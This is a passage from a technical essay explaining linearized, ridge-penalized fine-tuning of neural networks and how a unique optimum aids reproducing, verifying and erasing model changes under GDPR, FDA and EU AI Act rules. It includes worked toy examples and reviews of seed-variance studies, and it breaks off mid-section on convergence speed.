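# Convex Fine-Tuning as a Basis for Predictable and Auditable Model Changes

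## Fine-tuning, linearization and what an audit asks for

Convex fine-tuning is a family of methods for adapting a pretrained neural network to a new task by training a first-order approximation of the network around its pretrained weights. The developer chooses a loss and a penalty that give the training problem a single best solution. Anyone with the same starting weights, data and settings can then, in principle, reach the same result, check someone else's result, and calculate what each training example contributed to it. Ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee any of this. The difference matters most when someone has to answer for a change to a model, as when a manufacturer updates the software in a medical device or a company has to erase a customer's data.

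A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. We write $f(x; w)$ for its output on input $x$ with weights $w$. The input might be a photograph and the output a score for each possible label. Pretraining is a long training run on a large general dataset, which produces the pretrained weights $w_0$. Fine-tuning continues training from $w_0$ on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose.

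Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, such as the sum of squared errors over the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, that give how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In practice developers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time, so the order of the examples affects the path the weights take. A random seed, the number that initializes the random-number generator, usually fixes that order. It also fixes any noise the training program adds and the starting values of any new layer, such as the last layer, which developers replace because a new task tends to have new labels.

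The curvature matrix, or Hessian, will also matter throughout. The gradient gives the slope at a point, and the Hessian gives how fast that slope changes as the weights move. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with ten million weights has a Hessian with a hundred trillion entries, and people who work with it rely on approximations.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning is not convex

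With a single weight, the loss can be drawn as a curve. The curve is convex if the straight line between any two of its points never dips below it. A bowl is convex, even if its bottom is flat. On a convex curve, every local minimum is as low as the curve gets. A strongly convex curve must also bend upward everywhere by at least some fixed positive amount, so it can't have a flat bottom and has exactly one lowest point. With many weights, the same definitions apply along every straight line through the space of weights, and strong convexity means that the Hessian has at least that fixed amount of curvature in every direction.

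A network with two weights is enough to fail the test. Take

$$f(x; a, b) = a \cdot \max(0, b x),$$

where the max operation (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU) is the kink that many networks apply between layers. Suppose pretraining left $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, so that the input 1 gives the output 1, and the new task wants the output 2. The loss is $(f - 2)^2$. The weights $(1, 2)$ give a loss of zero, and so do $(2, 1)$. Halfway between them, at $(1.5, 1.5)$, the output is 2.25 and the loss is about 0.06. The straight line between two points of zero loss runs underneath the surface, so the loss is not convex. The trouble comes from multiplication: the weight in one layer scales the effect of the weight in the other, and every deep network has this structure many times over.

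Training with small steps from $(1, 1)$ leads to about $(1.41, 1.41)$, where the loss is zero. With a learning rate of 1, the first step lands on $(3, 3)$ and the second on $(-39, -39)$. There the max operation returns zero and the gradient vanishes, so the loss stays at 4 even if the developer then lowers the learning rate.

Real networks show this sensitivity too, though they rarely fail in such a clear-cut way. Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020), in *LQF* (Linear Quadratic Fine-Tuning), measured it on a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. The best step size for ordinary fine-tuning, adjusted for batch size and momentum, differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, and test accuracy could vary widely within that range. They also trained in instalments on a dataset of indoor scenes. Each time new images came in, they continued from the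 previous weights, using all the images seen so far. The ordinary network trained this way did substantially worse on test images than one retrained from scratch at each step.

Achille and colleagues attribute this to bad local minima, where every small step increases the loss although better solutions exist elsewhere. That may be right, but the setup suggests a slightly different reading. They stopped each round only once the training error had stayed below 0.5% for five passes through the data, so the network had fitted nearly everything it was shown. The shortfall came from which of the many well-fitting solutions it had reached, and the history of the run determined that. This makes the problem harder for an auditor, because the training error would not reveal it.

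### The linearized model

The remedy is to replace the network with its first-order Taylor approximation around the pretrained weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x; w) = f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0) \cdot (w - w_0).$$

The first term is the pretrained network's output. The second multiplies the change in each weight by the output's sensitivity to that weight and adds up the products. These sensitivities, called the tangent features of the input $x$, make up the gradient of the network's output, not the gradient of the loss used in gradient descent. They depend on $x$ and $w_0$ and stay fixed throughout training, so fitting the linearized model amounts to linear regression on the tangent features.

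In the two-weight network, the output's sensitivity to $a$ at the pretrained weights is $\max(0, x)$, and its sensitivity to $b$ is the same. The formula gives

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x; a, b) = (a + b - 1) \cdot \max(0, x).$$

The weights no longer multiply one another. Doubling a change in $a$ or $b$ doubles its effect on the output, which is what "linear in $w$" means. The kink in $x$ is still there. A linearized model of a large network also keeps the non-linear processing of inputs that the network learned in pretraining, so it can do more than a straight-line fit to raw pixels. It can also do more than a linear head, a final linear layer trained on the network's frozen features, because it has a tangent feature for every weight in every layer. The linear head is the simplest convex form of fine-tuning. Its output is already linear in the trained weights, so the Taylor formula doesn't change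 it.

Now the loss on the toy task is $(a + b - 3)^2$, which is convex but not yet strongly convex, because every pair of weights that adds up to 3 gives a loss of zero. The surface is a straight valley with a curvature of 4 across it and none along it, so two honest developers could finish at different points on the valley floor. A ridge penalty leaves only one minimum. It adds $\lambda$ times the squared size of the weight change to the loss, here $\lambda\,[(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2]$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it contributes a curvature of 1 in every direction, and the minimum is at $a = b = 1.4$. Gradient descent still needs a small enough learning rate to get there, but a run that overshoots can recover once the developer lowers the rate, because the surface has no dead region where it could get stuck. For squared error, the optimum also has an exact formula.

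At $(1.4, 1.4)$ the linearized model outputs 1.8 on the training input, while the original network with the same weights outputs 1.96. The original network's output is closer to the target here only by luck. The two are different models, and the guarantee of a single optimum applies only to the linearized one. A developer who trains the linearized model but deploys the original network with the new weights is deploying a model whose loss the training did not minimize. Keeping the guarantee requires deploying the linearized model, which reduces accuracy on some tasks.

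### Four demands on a model change

Calling a change to a model "auditable" can mean that someone can reproduce it, verify it, explain or predict its effect, or undo it.

Reproducing a change means starting from the same pretrained weights, data and settings and arriving at the same new weights, or at weights close enough that the difference has no practical effect. With ordinary fine-tuning, this requires a record of the seed, the data order and much of the computing environment, because a difference in any of them can lead to different final weights.

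To verify a model change, an auditor takes the finished weights and a statement of the data and procedure behind them, and checks whether the statement is true. The auditor can do this by repeating the training, so whatever makes a change reproducible also makes it verifiable, but this requires a second training run. With convex fine-tuning, the auditor may be able to check the weights with less computation, just as substituting a proposed solution into an equation can take seconds when solving it takes hours.

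Explaining a change means identifying which examples made the model give an answer and what it would have answered without them. Predicting a change means working out the effect of examples before training on them, such as what five hundred additional examples would do. Reproducibility isn't enough for either, because a developer who fixes the seed and uses deterministic hardware can repeat an ordinary fine-tuning run exactly without knowing what any one example did.

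Undoing a whole update only requires a copy of the old weights, whatever the training method. Removing the influence of one person's records while keeping everything else the model learned is much harder. The natural standard is the model the developer would have got by training without those records, but ordinary fine-tuning does not define a single such model, because retraining with a different seed or data order gives a different result. If the training objective has a unique optimum, the standard is a single set of weights.

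### What the rules ask for

Under European data protection law, a developer may have to undo the effects of training on personal data. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, under certain conditions, to have their personal data erased. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addresses how this and related duties apply to trained models. In the board's view, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so erasing the dataset may not be enough. If a developer processed data unlawfully, an authority can order the erasure of that part of the dataset or, if this is impossible and the measure is proportionate, of the whole dataset, the model or both. The board mentions retraining as a remedy that authorities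 may take into account.

Erasing data from a model may be technically complex, according to *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a commentary on the opinion. The board allowed for this difficulty: authorities may weigh a measure's technical and financial feasibility along with the gravity of the infringement and the volume of data. A method that makes removal cheap would therefore plausibly weaken a company's argument that removal is too burdensome.

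The EDPB also says that companies must be able to demonstrate that they comply, and that a company deploying someone else's model should have assessed whether the developer built it on unlawfully processed data. A developer's own declaration of conformity may count as evidence, but authorities need not treat it as conclusive. The board's test for anonymity depends on what someone could extract from the model, directly or through queries. A developer might therefore pass it without matching the weights that retraining would have produced. Removing a record perfectly from the fine-tuning data might still not be enough to pass if the same person's data also went into the pretrained weights. Linearization doesn't address that problem, because it takes the pretrained weights $w_0$ as given.

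In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly asks medical device manufacturers to predict and test the effects of changes. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get specified changes to an AI-enabled device authorized in advance, then make them without a new submission each time. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. Under the December 2024 edition, the impact assessment should compare the unmodified device with the device under each change separately, discuss how one change affects another, and describe the cumulative effect of all the changes. The plan should also make clear which methods support which change, for example in a table. If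 a retrained model misses the acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out. The agency also asks whether there is a plan to return devices to an earlier version.

The FDA's recommendations all concern the device's behaviour. "Verification" here means testing the modified device against its specifications, on data the developers kept out of training, and has little to do with proving where a set of weights came from. The undo they describe is the easy kind, restoring a stored version. The recommendations are not binding, but an authorized plan has legal force. A significant departure from the plan will likely require a new submission, and shipping the device without one can be unlawful.

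Further requirements may follow for generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. The paper sets no expectations for manufacturers (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026), but it raises the problem of systems that are non-deterministic and may keep changing after deployment. Convex training could be relevant to those changes, but it would not reduce randomness in how a finished model generates its answers.

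The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also treats planned changes more leniently than unplanned ones. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications. A provider who can predict what an update will do therefore has a better chance of keeping it within the plan.

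None of these rules prescribes a training method. The FDA comes closest by suggesting that manufacturers say whether retraining will change the loss function or the optimization method, but it leaves the choice to them. A company can comply with an erasure order by retraining without the data, and a device maker can meet its acceptance criteria with an ordinary network and a good test set. Since convex fine-tuning is not legally required, the case for it has to be that it meets some of the four demands with less effort or more certainty than retraining and testing do.

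That case starts from the opening claim of the paper by Achille and colleagues, that classifiers that are linear in their parameters and trained with a convex loss have "predictable behavior with respect to changes in the training data, initial conditions, and optimization", while deep networks under ordinary fine-tuning do not. If the starting point and the optimizer do not affect the result, another party can reproduce it and perhaps verify it without repeating the training. A developer who can predict how the model responds to a change in the data can also calculate an example's effect on the model and remove it. The paper tested only part of this, on image classifiers. Its experiments covered training in instalments, sensitivity to the learning rate and the influence of single examples, and it left machine unlearning, the removal of data from a trained model, to future work.

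## How linearization gives fine-tuning a single optimum

Training the linearized model on squared error with a ridge penalty is ridge regression, a standard statistical method whose solution has an exact formula.

### The objective and its minimizer

Suppose there are $N$ training examples and the network has $K$ outputs, one per label, which makes $m = NK$ training outputs. The developer trains $P$ weights, and $\delta = w - w_0$ is the list of changes to them. Let $G$ be the matrix of tangent features, with one row for each training output and one column for each weight. Let $r$ be the list of residual targets, each of which is a target minus the pretrained network's output. A weight change $\delta$ changes the training outputs by $G\delta$, so the remaining errors are $r - G\delta$ and the objective is

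$$L(\delta) = \|r - G\delta\|^2 + \lambda \|\delta\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ means the sum of the squared entries. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L(\delta) = 2\left[(G^\top G + \lambda I)\,\delta - G^\top r\right].$$

Here $G^\top$ is $G$ with its rows and columns exchanged, and $I$ is the identity matrix. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

$$\delta^* = (G^\top G + \lambda I)^{-1} G^\top r, \qquad w^* = w_0 + \delta^*.$$

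The Hessian is $2(G^\top G + \lambda I)$. The curvature along any unit vector $v$ is $2\|Gv\|^2 + 2\lambda$, which is at least $2\lambda$ because $\|Gv\|^2$ can't be negative. So for any positive $\lambda$ the objective is strongly convex, $G^\top G + \lambda I$ is invertible, and $\delta^*$ is the only point where the gradient is zero. The formula for $\delta^*$ contains no seed, learning rate or data order. Shuffling the examples reorders the rows of $G$ and $r$ together, which leaves $G^\top G$ and $G^\top r$ unchanged.

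### A problem with three examples

The smallest useful case has a single trainable weight. Let $w$ stand for the change in that weight, and take $\lambda = 1$ and three examples with one output each:

| Example | Tangent feature $g$ | Residual target $r$ | Fitted value $g w^*$ | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.571 | −0.571 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3.143 | −0.143 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1.571 | 2.429 |

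The objective is

$$(1-w)^2 + (3-2w)^2 + (4-w)^2 + w^2 = 7w^2 - 22w + 26.$$

Here $G^\top G = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6$ and $G^\top r = 1 + 6 + 4 = 11$, so

$$w^* = \frac{11}{6 + 1} = \frac{11}{7} \approx 1.571.$$

The curvature is 14 everywhere. Examples A and C have the same tangent feature but different residual targets, so no value of $w$ can fit both. Without the penalty, the optimum would be $11/6$, about 1.833.

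The result depends on how the developer writes the objective, and papers differ on this. Achille and colleagues put $\lambda/2$ in front of the penalty, which gives 1.692 for the same three examples and $\lambda = 1$. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026), a paper on estimating the effect of deleting training data, also uses $\lambda/2$ but averages the loss over the examples. With the same squared errors, that gives 1.467. Someone who knows only that the developer used "ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$" can't check the weights.

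Achille and colleagues' formula for the optimum doesn't follow from their objective. It has $\lambda$ where the objective gives $\lambda/2$, it sets the weights equal to an expression for the weight change, and its matrix dimensions don't match. These errors didn't affect their trained models, because they used gradient descent and never evaluated the formula. But an auditor who used the formula would compare the developer's weights with the wrong values.

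### Why the objective needs a penalty

In the three-example problem, the data alone determine $w$, and the penalty only pulls it towards zero. But when a whole network is fine-tuned, its weights usually far outnumber the training outputs. For example, Achille and colleagues trained on 1,020 photographs from Oxford Flowers, a dataset with 102 kinds of flower, which gives 104,040 training outputs. A ResNet-50 with a new output layer for this task has about 24 million weights, so the weights can move in more than 23 million independent directions without changing any training output. Along those directions $Gv = 0$, so without the penalty the curvature is zero and the objective has a flat valley floor, like the one in the two-weight network but with millions of dimensions. The outputs on new photographs can still vary along the floor, so two models with the same training loss may classify a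 new photograph differently.

With a penalty in the objective, the optimum is the same whichever optimizer is used. Without the penalty, plain gradient descent from $w_0$ still settles on a single solution. Every gradient of the squared error is a combination of the rows of $G$, so the weights never move along the flat directions, and the run approaches the smallest weight change that fits the data best. But the objective itself doesn't single out that solution. A different starting point can lead to a different solution with the same loss, and so can an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (Liu, Golatkar and Soatto, 2023) uses Adam to train linearized vision transformers, a newer type of image network than the ResNet.

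A hard limit on the size of the weight change, which Liu and colleagues also tried, is not a full substitute because it guarantees a single solution only when it is tight enough to prevent the best fit. That solution lies at the edge of the permitted region. With a looser limit, many best-fitting solutions can lie inside the region.

Any positive $\lambda$ makes the optimum unique. But in the flat directions the penalty is the only source of curvature, so gradient descent can take very long to converge there with the values of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$ that Achille and colleagues tried.

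### The kernel form

The formula for $\delta^*$ requires solving a system with one equation per weight. The same optimum can also come from a system with one equation per training output. At the optimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\lambda \delta^* = G^\top (r - G\delta^*).$$

The weight change is therefore a combination of the rows of $G$. Write it as $\delta^* = G^\top a$, with one coefficient per training output, $a = (r - G\delta^*)/\lambda$. Substituting $G^\top a$ for $\delta^*$ in the definition of $a$ gives

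$$(GG^\top + \lambda I)\, a = r, \qquad a = (GG^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} r.$$

The matrix $GG^\top$, called the kernel matrix, contains the inner product of the tangent features for every pair of training outputs. Each coefficient is the remaining error on a training output, divided by $\lambda$. In the three-example problem $\lambda = 1$, so the coefficients are the remaining errors in the table: $-4/7$ for A, $-1/7$ for B and $17/7$ for C. Multiplying each coefficient by its tangent feature and adding the products gives $11/7$.

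For a new input $x$ with tangent features $g(x)$, the linearized model's output is

$$f(x; w_0) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \; g(x) \cdot g_j ,$$

where $g_j$ is row $j$ of $G$. The formula shows how much each training output adds to the prediction. It does not show what would happen without that example, because deleting one example changes the coefficients of the others. Evaluating the sum for every new input means comparing it with the whole training set, so a developer would normally convert the coefficients to weights once, with $\delta^* = G^\top a$, and then run the model as usual.

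The kernel form needs less memory when the number of training outputs is far below the number of weights. For Oxford Flowers, the kernel matrix has about 11 billion entries, or 43 gigabytes at four bytes each, which fits in the memory of a large server. The matrix $G^\top G$ for a ResNet-50 would have more than 500 trillion entries. But the kernel matrix grows with the square of both the number of examples and the number of labels. Achille and colleagues also trained on Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects in 256 categories, with 60 images per category. The 3.9 million training outputs are still only a sixth of the number of weights, but the kernel matrix would take some 60 terabytes, more than such a server can hold in memory.

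Sun and Valaee compared the speed of working with the coefficients and working with the weights on a task that uses the same matrices. The task was to estimate the weights a linearized network would have after some of its training data were removed. One of their networks had about 2.9 million weights and 20,000 training outputs from 2,000 images of handwritten digits. Working with the coefficients was generally faster, but they assumed that the kernel matrix had already been computed and stored, so the result applies best when the matrix is reused for many calculations.

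Liu and colleagues call their training objective "simply ridge regression", but they consider that its closed form would take too much computation, so they train by gradient descent, as Achille and colleagues do. For a linear head, the closed form is practical. A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, and with squared error the weights for each label form a separate regression. These regressions share the same $G^\top G$, a matrix of about four million entries, so a laptop can solve them in seconds.

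### Other losses, and cross-entropy in particular

Sun and Valaee prove that fine-tuning a linearized model has a single optimum for any loss that is convex in the model's outputs, not just squared error, provided that $\lambda$ is above zero. When the weights of a linearized model move along a straight line, its outputs do too, so a loss that is convex in the outputs is also convex in the weights. Adding the ridge penalty makes the objective strongly convex, which guarantees that the optimum is unique.

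Their theorem also guarantees unique kernel coefficients if the matrix of tangent features $G$ has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A training set with an exact duplicate fails this condition, and so do the three examples above, because their tangent features 1, 2 and 1 are multiples of one another. Adding 2 to A's coefficient and subtracting 1 from B's changes the weight by $2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 2 = 0$, so the model and the value of the objective stay the same. The linear system $(GG^\top + \lambda I)a = r$ still has only one solution, but a developer who finds the coefficients by gradient descent on the objective may get different ones. An auditor should therefore compare weights or outputs before treating mismatched coefficients as a sign of a problem.

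The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. Softmax computes the probabilities by exponentiating the outputs and dividing each result by the total. Liu and Soatto (2023) point out in *Tangent Model Composition for Ensembling and Continual Fine-tuning* that squared error and cross-entropy are both convex for a linearized model. With the ridge penalty, each has exactly one optimum. The two losses differ in two ways that matter for an audit.

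With squared error, the Hessian $2(G^\top G + \lambda I)$ is the same at every point. It doesn't even depend on the labels, so a developer could compute it before anyone has labelled the data. With cross-entropy, the Hessian is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i^\top \left(\mathrm{diag}(p_i) - p_i p_i^\top\right) G_i + 2\lambda I,$$

where $G_i$ holds the rows of $G$ for example $i$, $p_i$ is the model's list of probabilities for that example, and $\mathrm{diag}(p_i)$ is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. As the weights change, so do the probabilities, and the curvature fades as the model becomes confident.

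Cross-entropy also has no closed-form solution, because the unknown weights sit inside the exponentials. For a single example with tangent feature 1 and two possible labels, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-w})$. Without a penalty there is no optimum, since the loss keeps falling as $w$ grows. Adding $w^2$ creates one where $1/(1 + e^w) = 2w$. This equation can't be rearranged to isolate $w$, but a few rounds of numerical approximation give about 0.222. On a larger problem, Newton's method approximates the optimum by solving a sequence of weighted ridge regressions. The optimum is as well defined as with squared error, but every calculation about it, including how it would change if an example were missing, takes repeated approximation instead of one linear solve.

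Some versions of squared error also seem to train linearized image models better than cross-entropy does. Achille and colleagues found that returning to cross-entropy hurt their method more than reversing any other change they had made. They explain that a linearized model's outputs can grow large and saturate the softmax, after which only the last layer learns effectively. The scale of the targets also matters. They set the target for the correct label to 15 instead of 1, and Liu and colleagues did the same but also let errors on the correct label have a different weight from other errors. Across seven datasets, this rescaled loss beat cross-entropy by 1.5% on average and plain squared error by 9.0%. The rescaled loss is still quadratic, and its optimum is $(G^\top A G + \lambda I)^{-1} G^\top A r$, where $A$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights on the errors.

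But I don't think this shows that squared error is better in general. When Liu and colleagues replaced the penalty with the hard limit, the rescaled loss did better under a tight limit, but cross-entropy did better under a loose one.

Ordinary training usually lacks the clear reference point that either loss provides here. Its result depends on the seed and data order. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) also note in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that the final weights often have a non-zero gradient, so more training on the same data would change the model again. They add that this is not much of a concern for convex objectives. That is true at the optimum, but a developer who stops a convex run early also has weights with a non-zero gradient.

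### What the optimum still depends on

The optimum is unique only for a given set of pretrained weights, data, loss and $\lambda$, and for given starting values of any new output layer. The pretrained weights affect both the tangent features and the residual targets. An auditor needs the weights file itself, because a description of how the developer obtained the weights may not be enough to reproduce them. For example, Achille and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in their network with leaky ReLUs, which let a fraction of each negative value through, then trained the modified network on ImageNet for one more pass with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Repeating that pass with another seed would give a different $w_0$ and hence a different optimum.

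The data include any processing applied to the images. Achille and colleagues tried both random crops with flips and fixed central crops, and reported the best result. With random crops, each pass uses a different version of each image, so the objective is an average over all possible crops, and any actual run only samples from them. Liu and colleagues used no such augmentation.

Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values by their mean and variance, can cause a related problem. In training mode, it computes these from the current batch, so an image's tangent features would depend on the other images in the batch. To keep the model linear, Achille and colleagues froze the mean and variance at their stored values.

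The developer also chooses the penalty strength $\lambda$. Achille and colleagues trained on Caltech-256 with five values between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, then continued training from the solution for one value using each of the others. The test errors were similar to those from training afresh, as expected if each $\lambda$ has its own single optimum, although similar errors don't prove that the weights matched. Raising $\lambda$ adds curvature but can lower accuracy. When Sun and Valaee trained a network and its linearization to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, larger values made the test accuracy progressively worse.

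The easiest dependence to overlook is the new output layer. Suppose the network computes features $\phi(x)$ and multiplies them by an output layer $V$, so that $f(x) = V^\top \phi(x)$. The tangent features for the weights in $V$ are the features $\phi(x)$ themselves. For the weights in the layers below, they are

$$V_0^\top J(x),$$

where $V_0$ holds the starting values of the output layer and $J(x)$ holds the sensitivities of $\phi(x)$ to the lower weights. If the developer sets $V_0$ to zero, all the tangent features below the output layer are zero as well. The lower weights then can't affect the fit, the penalty holds them at their pretrained values, and what remains is a linear head. If the developer draws $V_0$ at random, the lower layers contribute, but both the tangent features and the pretrained outputs now depend on the seed.

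The two-weight network $f(x; a, b) = a \cdot \max(0, bx)$ shows how large this effect can be. Suppose $a$ is the new output layer, $b$ still starts at 1, $\lambda$ is still 0.5, and the target for the input 1 is still 2. Each starting value of $a$ gives a unique optimum, but the optima are different models. At its optimum, the linearized model outputs 1.8 if $a$ starts at 1, 1.4 if it starts at −1, and 1.33 if it starts at 0.

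*Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning* (Mu, Liang and Li, 2020) first trains a linear classifier on the frozen features, then linearizes around the network with this classifier as its output layer, instead of a zero or random one. If the developer gives the classifier its own ridge penalty and trains it to its optimum, the result doesn't depend on a random seed. But the tangent features now depend on the fine-tuning data. Deleting one example changes the classifier, which changes every other example's tangent features for the layers below it. A removal formula that keeps $G$ fixed would miss that part of the deleted example's influence.

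Achille and colleagues write that they linearize by this procedure, with batch normalization as the main difference. Their new output layer therefore probably started from a trained classifier, but they do not give the layer's starting values.

Before linearizing, Liu and colleagues often reset the classification layer and the last attention block, one of the repeated units of a transformer, to random values. They say they do this because the later layers are too specialized for the pretraining task. Resetting the last attention block improved average accuracy by 1.5%. The reset was part of the best configuration on six of seven datasets when they trained only the last block, but when they trained the last seven blocks, the best configuration on every dataset kept the pretrained weights.

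A developer who uses such a reset can still offer a unique optimum, but has to publish the random values along with $w_0$, or at least the seed and the exact code that generated them. If an image network was pretrained together with a text encoder, a cleaner solution is to compute the output layer from the label names and freeze it. Its values then don't depend on a seed or on the fine-tuning examples.

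## Reproducing the result: seeds, data order and rounding

Once a developer fixes everything that defines the objective, including the starting output layer, a new seed or data order can't change the optimum of a linearized model. It can still change the trained weights, because training may stop before reaching the optimum. Ordinary fine-tuning has no single optimum, and its results vary more than one would expect from its average scores.

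### How much ordinary fine-tuning varies

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language-understanding tests. They trained it five times on each task and changed only the seed. Besides the scores, they measured how often two runs gave the same answer to the same test item. Six of the tasks show the range:

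| Task | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Items on which two runs agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 94.53 | 0.16 | 96.84 |
| BoolQ | 85.05 | 0.24 | 94.78 |
| WiC | 68.4 | 2.83 | 79.09 |
| MultiRC | 79.01 | 12.21 | 76.16 |
| COPA | 73.2 | 12.83 | 67.6 |
| RTE (SuperGLUE version) | 69.6 | 18.22 | 71.84 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score hardly depended on the seed, but two runs gave different answers to about one question in twenty. An auditor who compared only the scores would miss that the runs made some of their mistakes on different questions. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, two runs agreed on 67.6% of the items. For comparison, two models that were each right 73.2% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree on about 61%.

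RTE tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The spread is so wide that some runs probably failed to learn the task. For example, three runs at 84.5% and two at 47.3%, which is no better than guessing, would produce the reported average and standard deviation.

Zhou and colleagues report two figures for MRPC, a paraphrase task, that can't both be right. They give an average accuracy of 90.34% but say that two runs were both correct on only 52.33% of the items. If each run is right about 90% of the time, both must be right on at least 80% of the items. They use MRPC to argue that stable scores can hide unstable predictions, but the BoolQ results support that argument without this inconsistency. The exact figures may not carry over to current language models, because they come from only five seeds and one older model.

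*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) also reports failed runs, in a much larger experiment that fine-tuned the language model BERT 2,100 times. On each of three small tasks, the experiment combined 25 sets of starting values for the new output layer with 25 data orders. On RTE, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 6.9 points. Holding either the starting values or the data order fixed reduced it only to 6.6 or 6.7 points, although the new layer contained just 0.0006% of the model's weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in pretraining. Averaging the outputs of several models helps only if the models differ, and varying either the data order or the starting weights alone gave most of the benefit of varying both.

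The best of the 625 BERT runs on RTE scored 77.3% on the validation data, while earlier publications had reported about 70% for the same model. A developer can raise the reported score by trying many seeds and keeping the best, so an auditor would need to know about the discarded runs to interpret that score. Trying more seeds does not improve the result when the objective is convex and trained to its optimum.

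A change far smaller than a new seed can produce a different network. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In each set of 100 runs, they varied only one source of randomness: the starting weights, the data order, the random image augmentation, or the rounding in the low-level software. Whichever source they varied, two of the resulting networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images.

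Then they held all of these fixed and changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The networks classified 10.6% of the test images differently, as many as with new starting weights. In one pair of runs that differed only in this way, the accuracies were 41.27% and 30.85% after three passes through the data, although both ended near 90%.

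These networks started from random weights, so the percentages don't apply directly to fine-tuning. But instability also arose later in training, so a good starting point may not prevent it. When Summers and Dinneen kept the first 50 of 500 passes identical and then introduced randomness, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as with randomness from the start. They also repeated the one-bit experiment on ImageNet with 20 runs. The standard deviation of the accuracy was only 0.09 points, but two networks classified 20.6% of the images differently.

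### Order matters until the run converges

A linearized model doesn't escape the effects of data order automatically. Take the three-example problem again, with tangent features 1, 2 and 1, residual targets 1, 3 and 4, and an optimum of $11/7 \approx 1.571$. Stochastic gradient descent with one example per step and a learning rate of 0.2 updates the weight change by

$$w := w + 0.2\left[g\,(r - gw) - \frac{w}{3}\right].$$

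Each step uses one example's error and a third of the penalty. (The factor of 2 from differentiating the squares is part of the learning rate.) Starting from zero, one pass through the data gives:

| Order | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.200 | 1.227 | 1.700 |
| C, B, A | 0.800 | 1.307 | 1.158 |

The last example has a disproportionate effect on the final weight. The weight ends up too high when C comes last, because C has the largest target relative to its tangent feature, and too low when A comes last.

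More passes don't close the gap if the learning rate stays the same. Repeating the first order indefinitely leaves the weight at 1.831 at the end of each pass, and repeating the second leaves it at 1.248, so the gap is slightly wider than after one pass. With a learning rate of 0.02, the two runs settle at 1.593 and 1.543. They both approach 1.571 only as the developer lowers the rate towards zero.

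Alternatively, the developer can add up the contributions of all three examples before each step. The bracketed terms then sum to $11 - 7w$, which doesn't depend on the order, and ten steps at the original rate of 0.2 bring the weight within 0.0002 of the optimum. On a large dataset each step requires a full pass over the data, so a practical compromise is to start with small batches and finish with full gradients.

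The update rule also shrinks small disturbances. If two runs use the same order but start a small distance apart, the three steps multiply that distance by $0.733 \times 0.133 \times 0.733$, or about 0.07, so a one-bit change in the starting value soon becomes too small to represent. Summers and Dinneen observed this stability in linear classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, where a one-bit change in the starting weights did not change any test predictions. When they added one hidden layer, the standard deviation of the accuracy rose from zero to 0.28 points.

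### Why a convex run can be slow to converge

With millions of weights, the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. Near the optimum of a quadratic loss, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error along a direction of curvature $h$ by

$$1 - \eta h.$$

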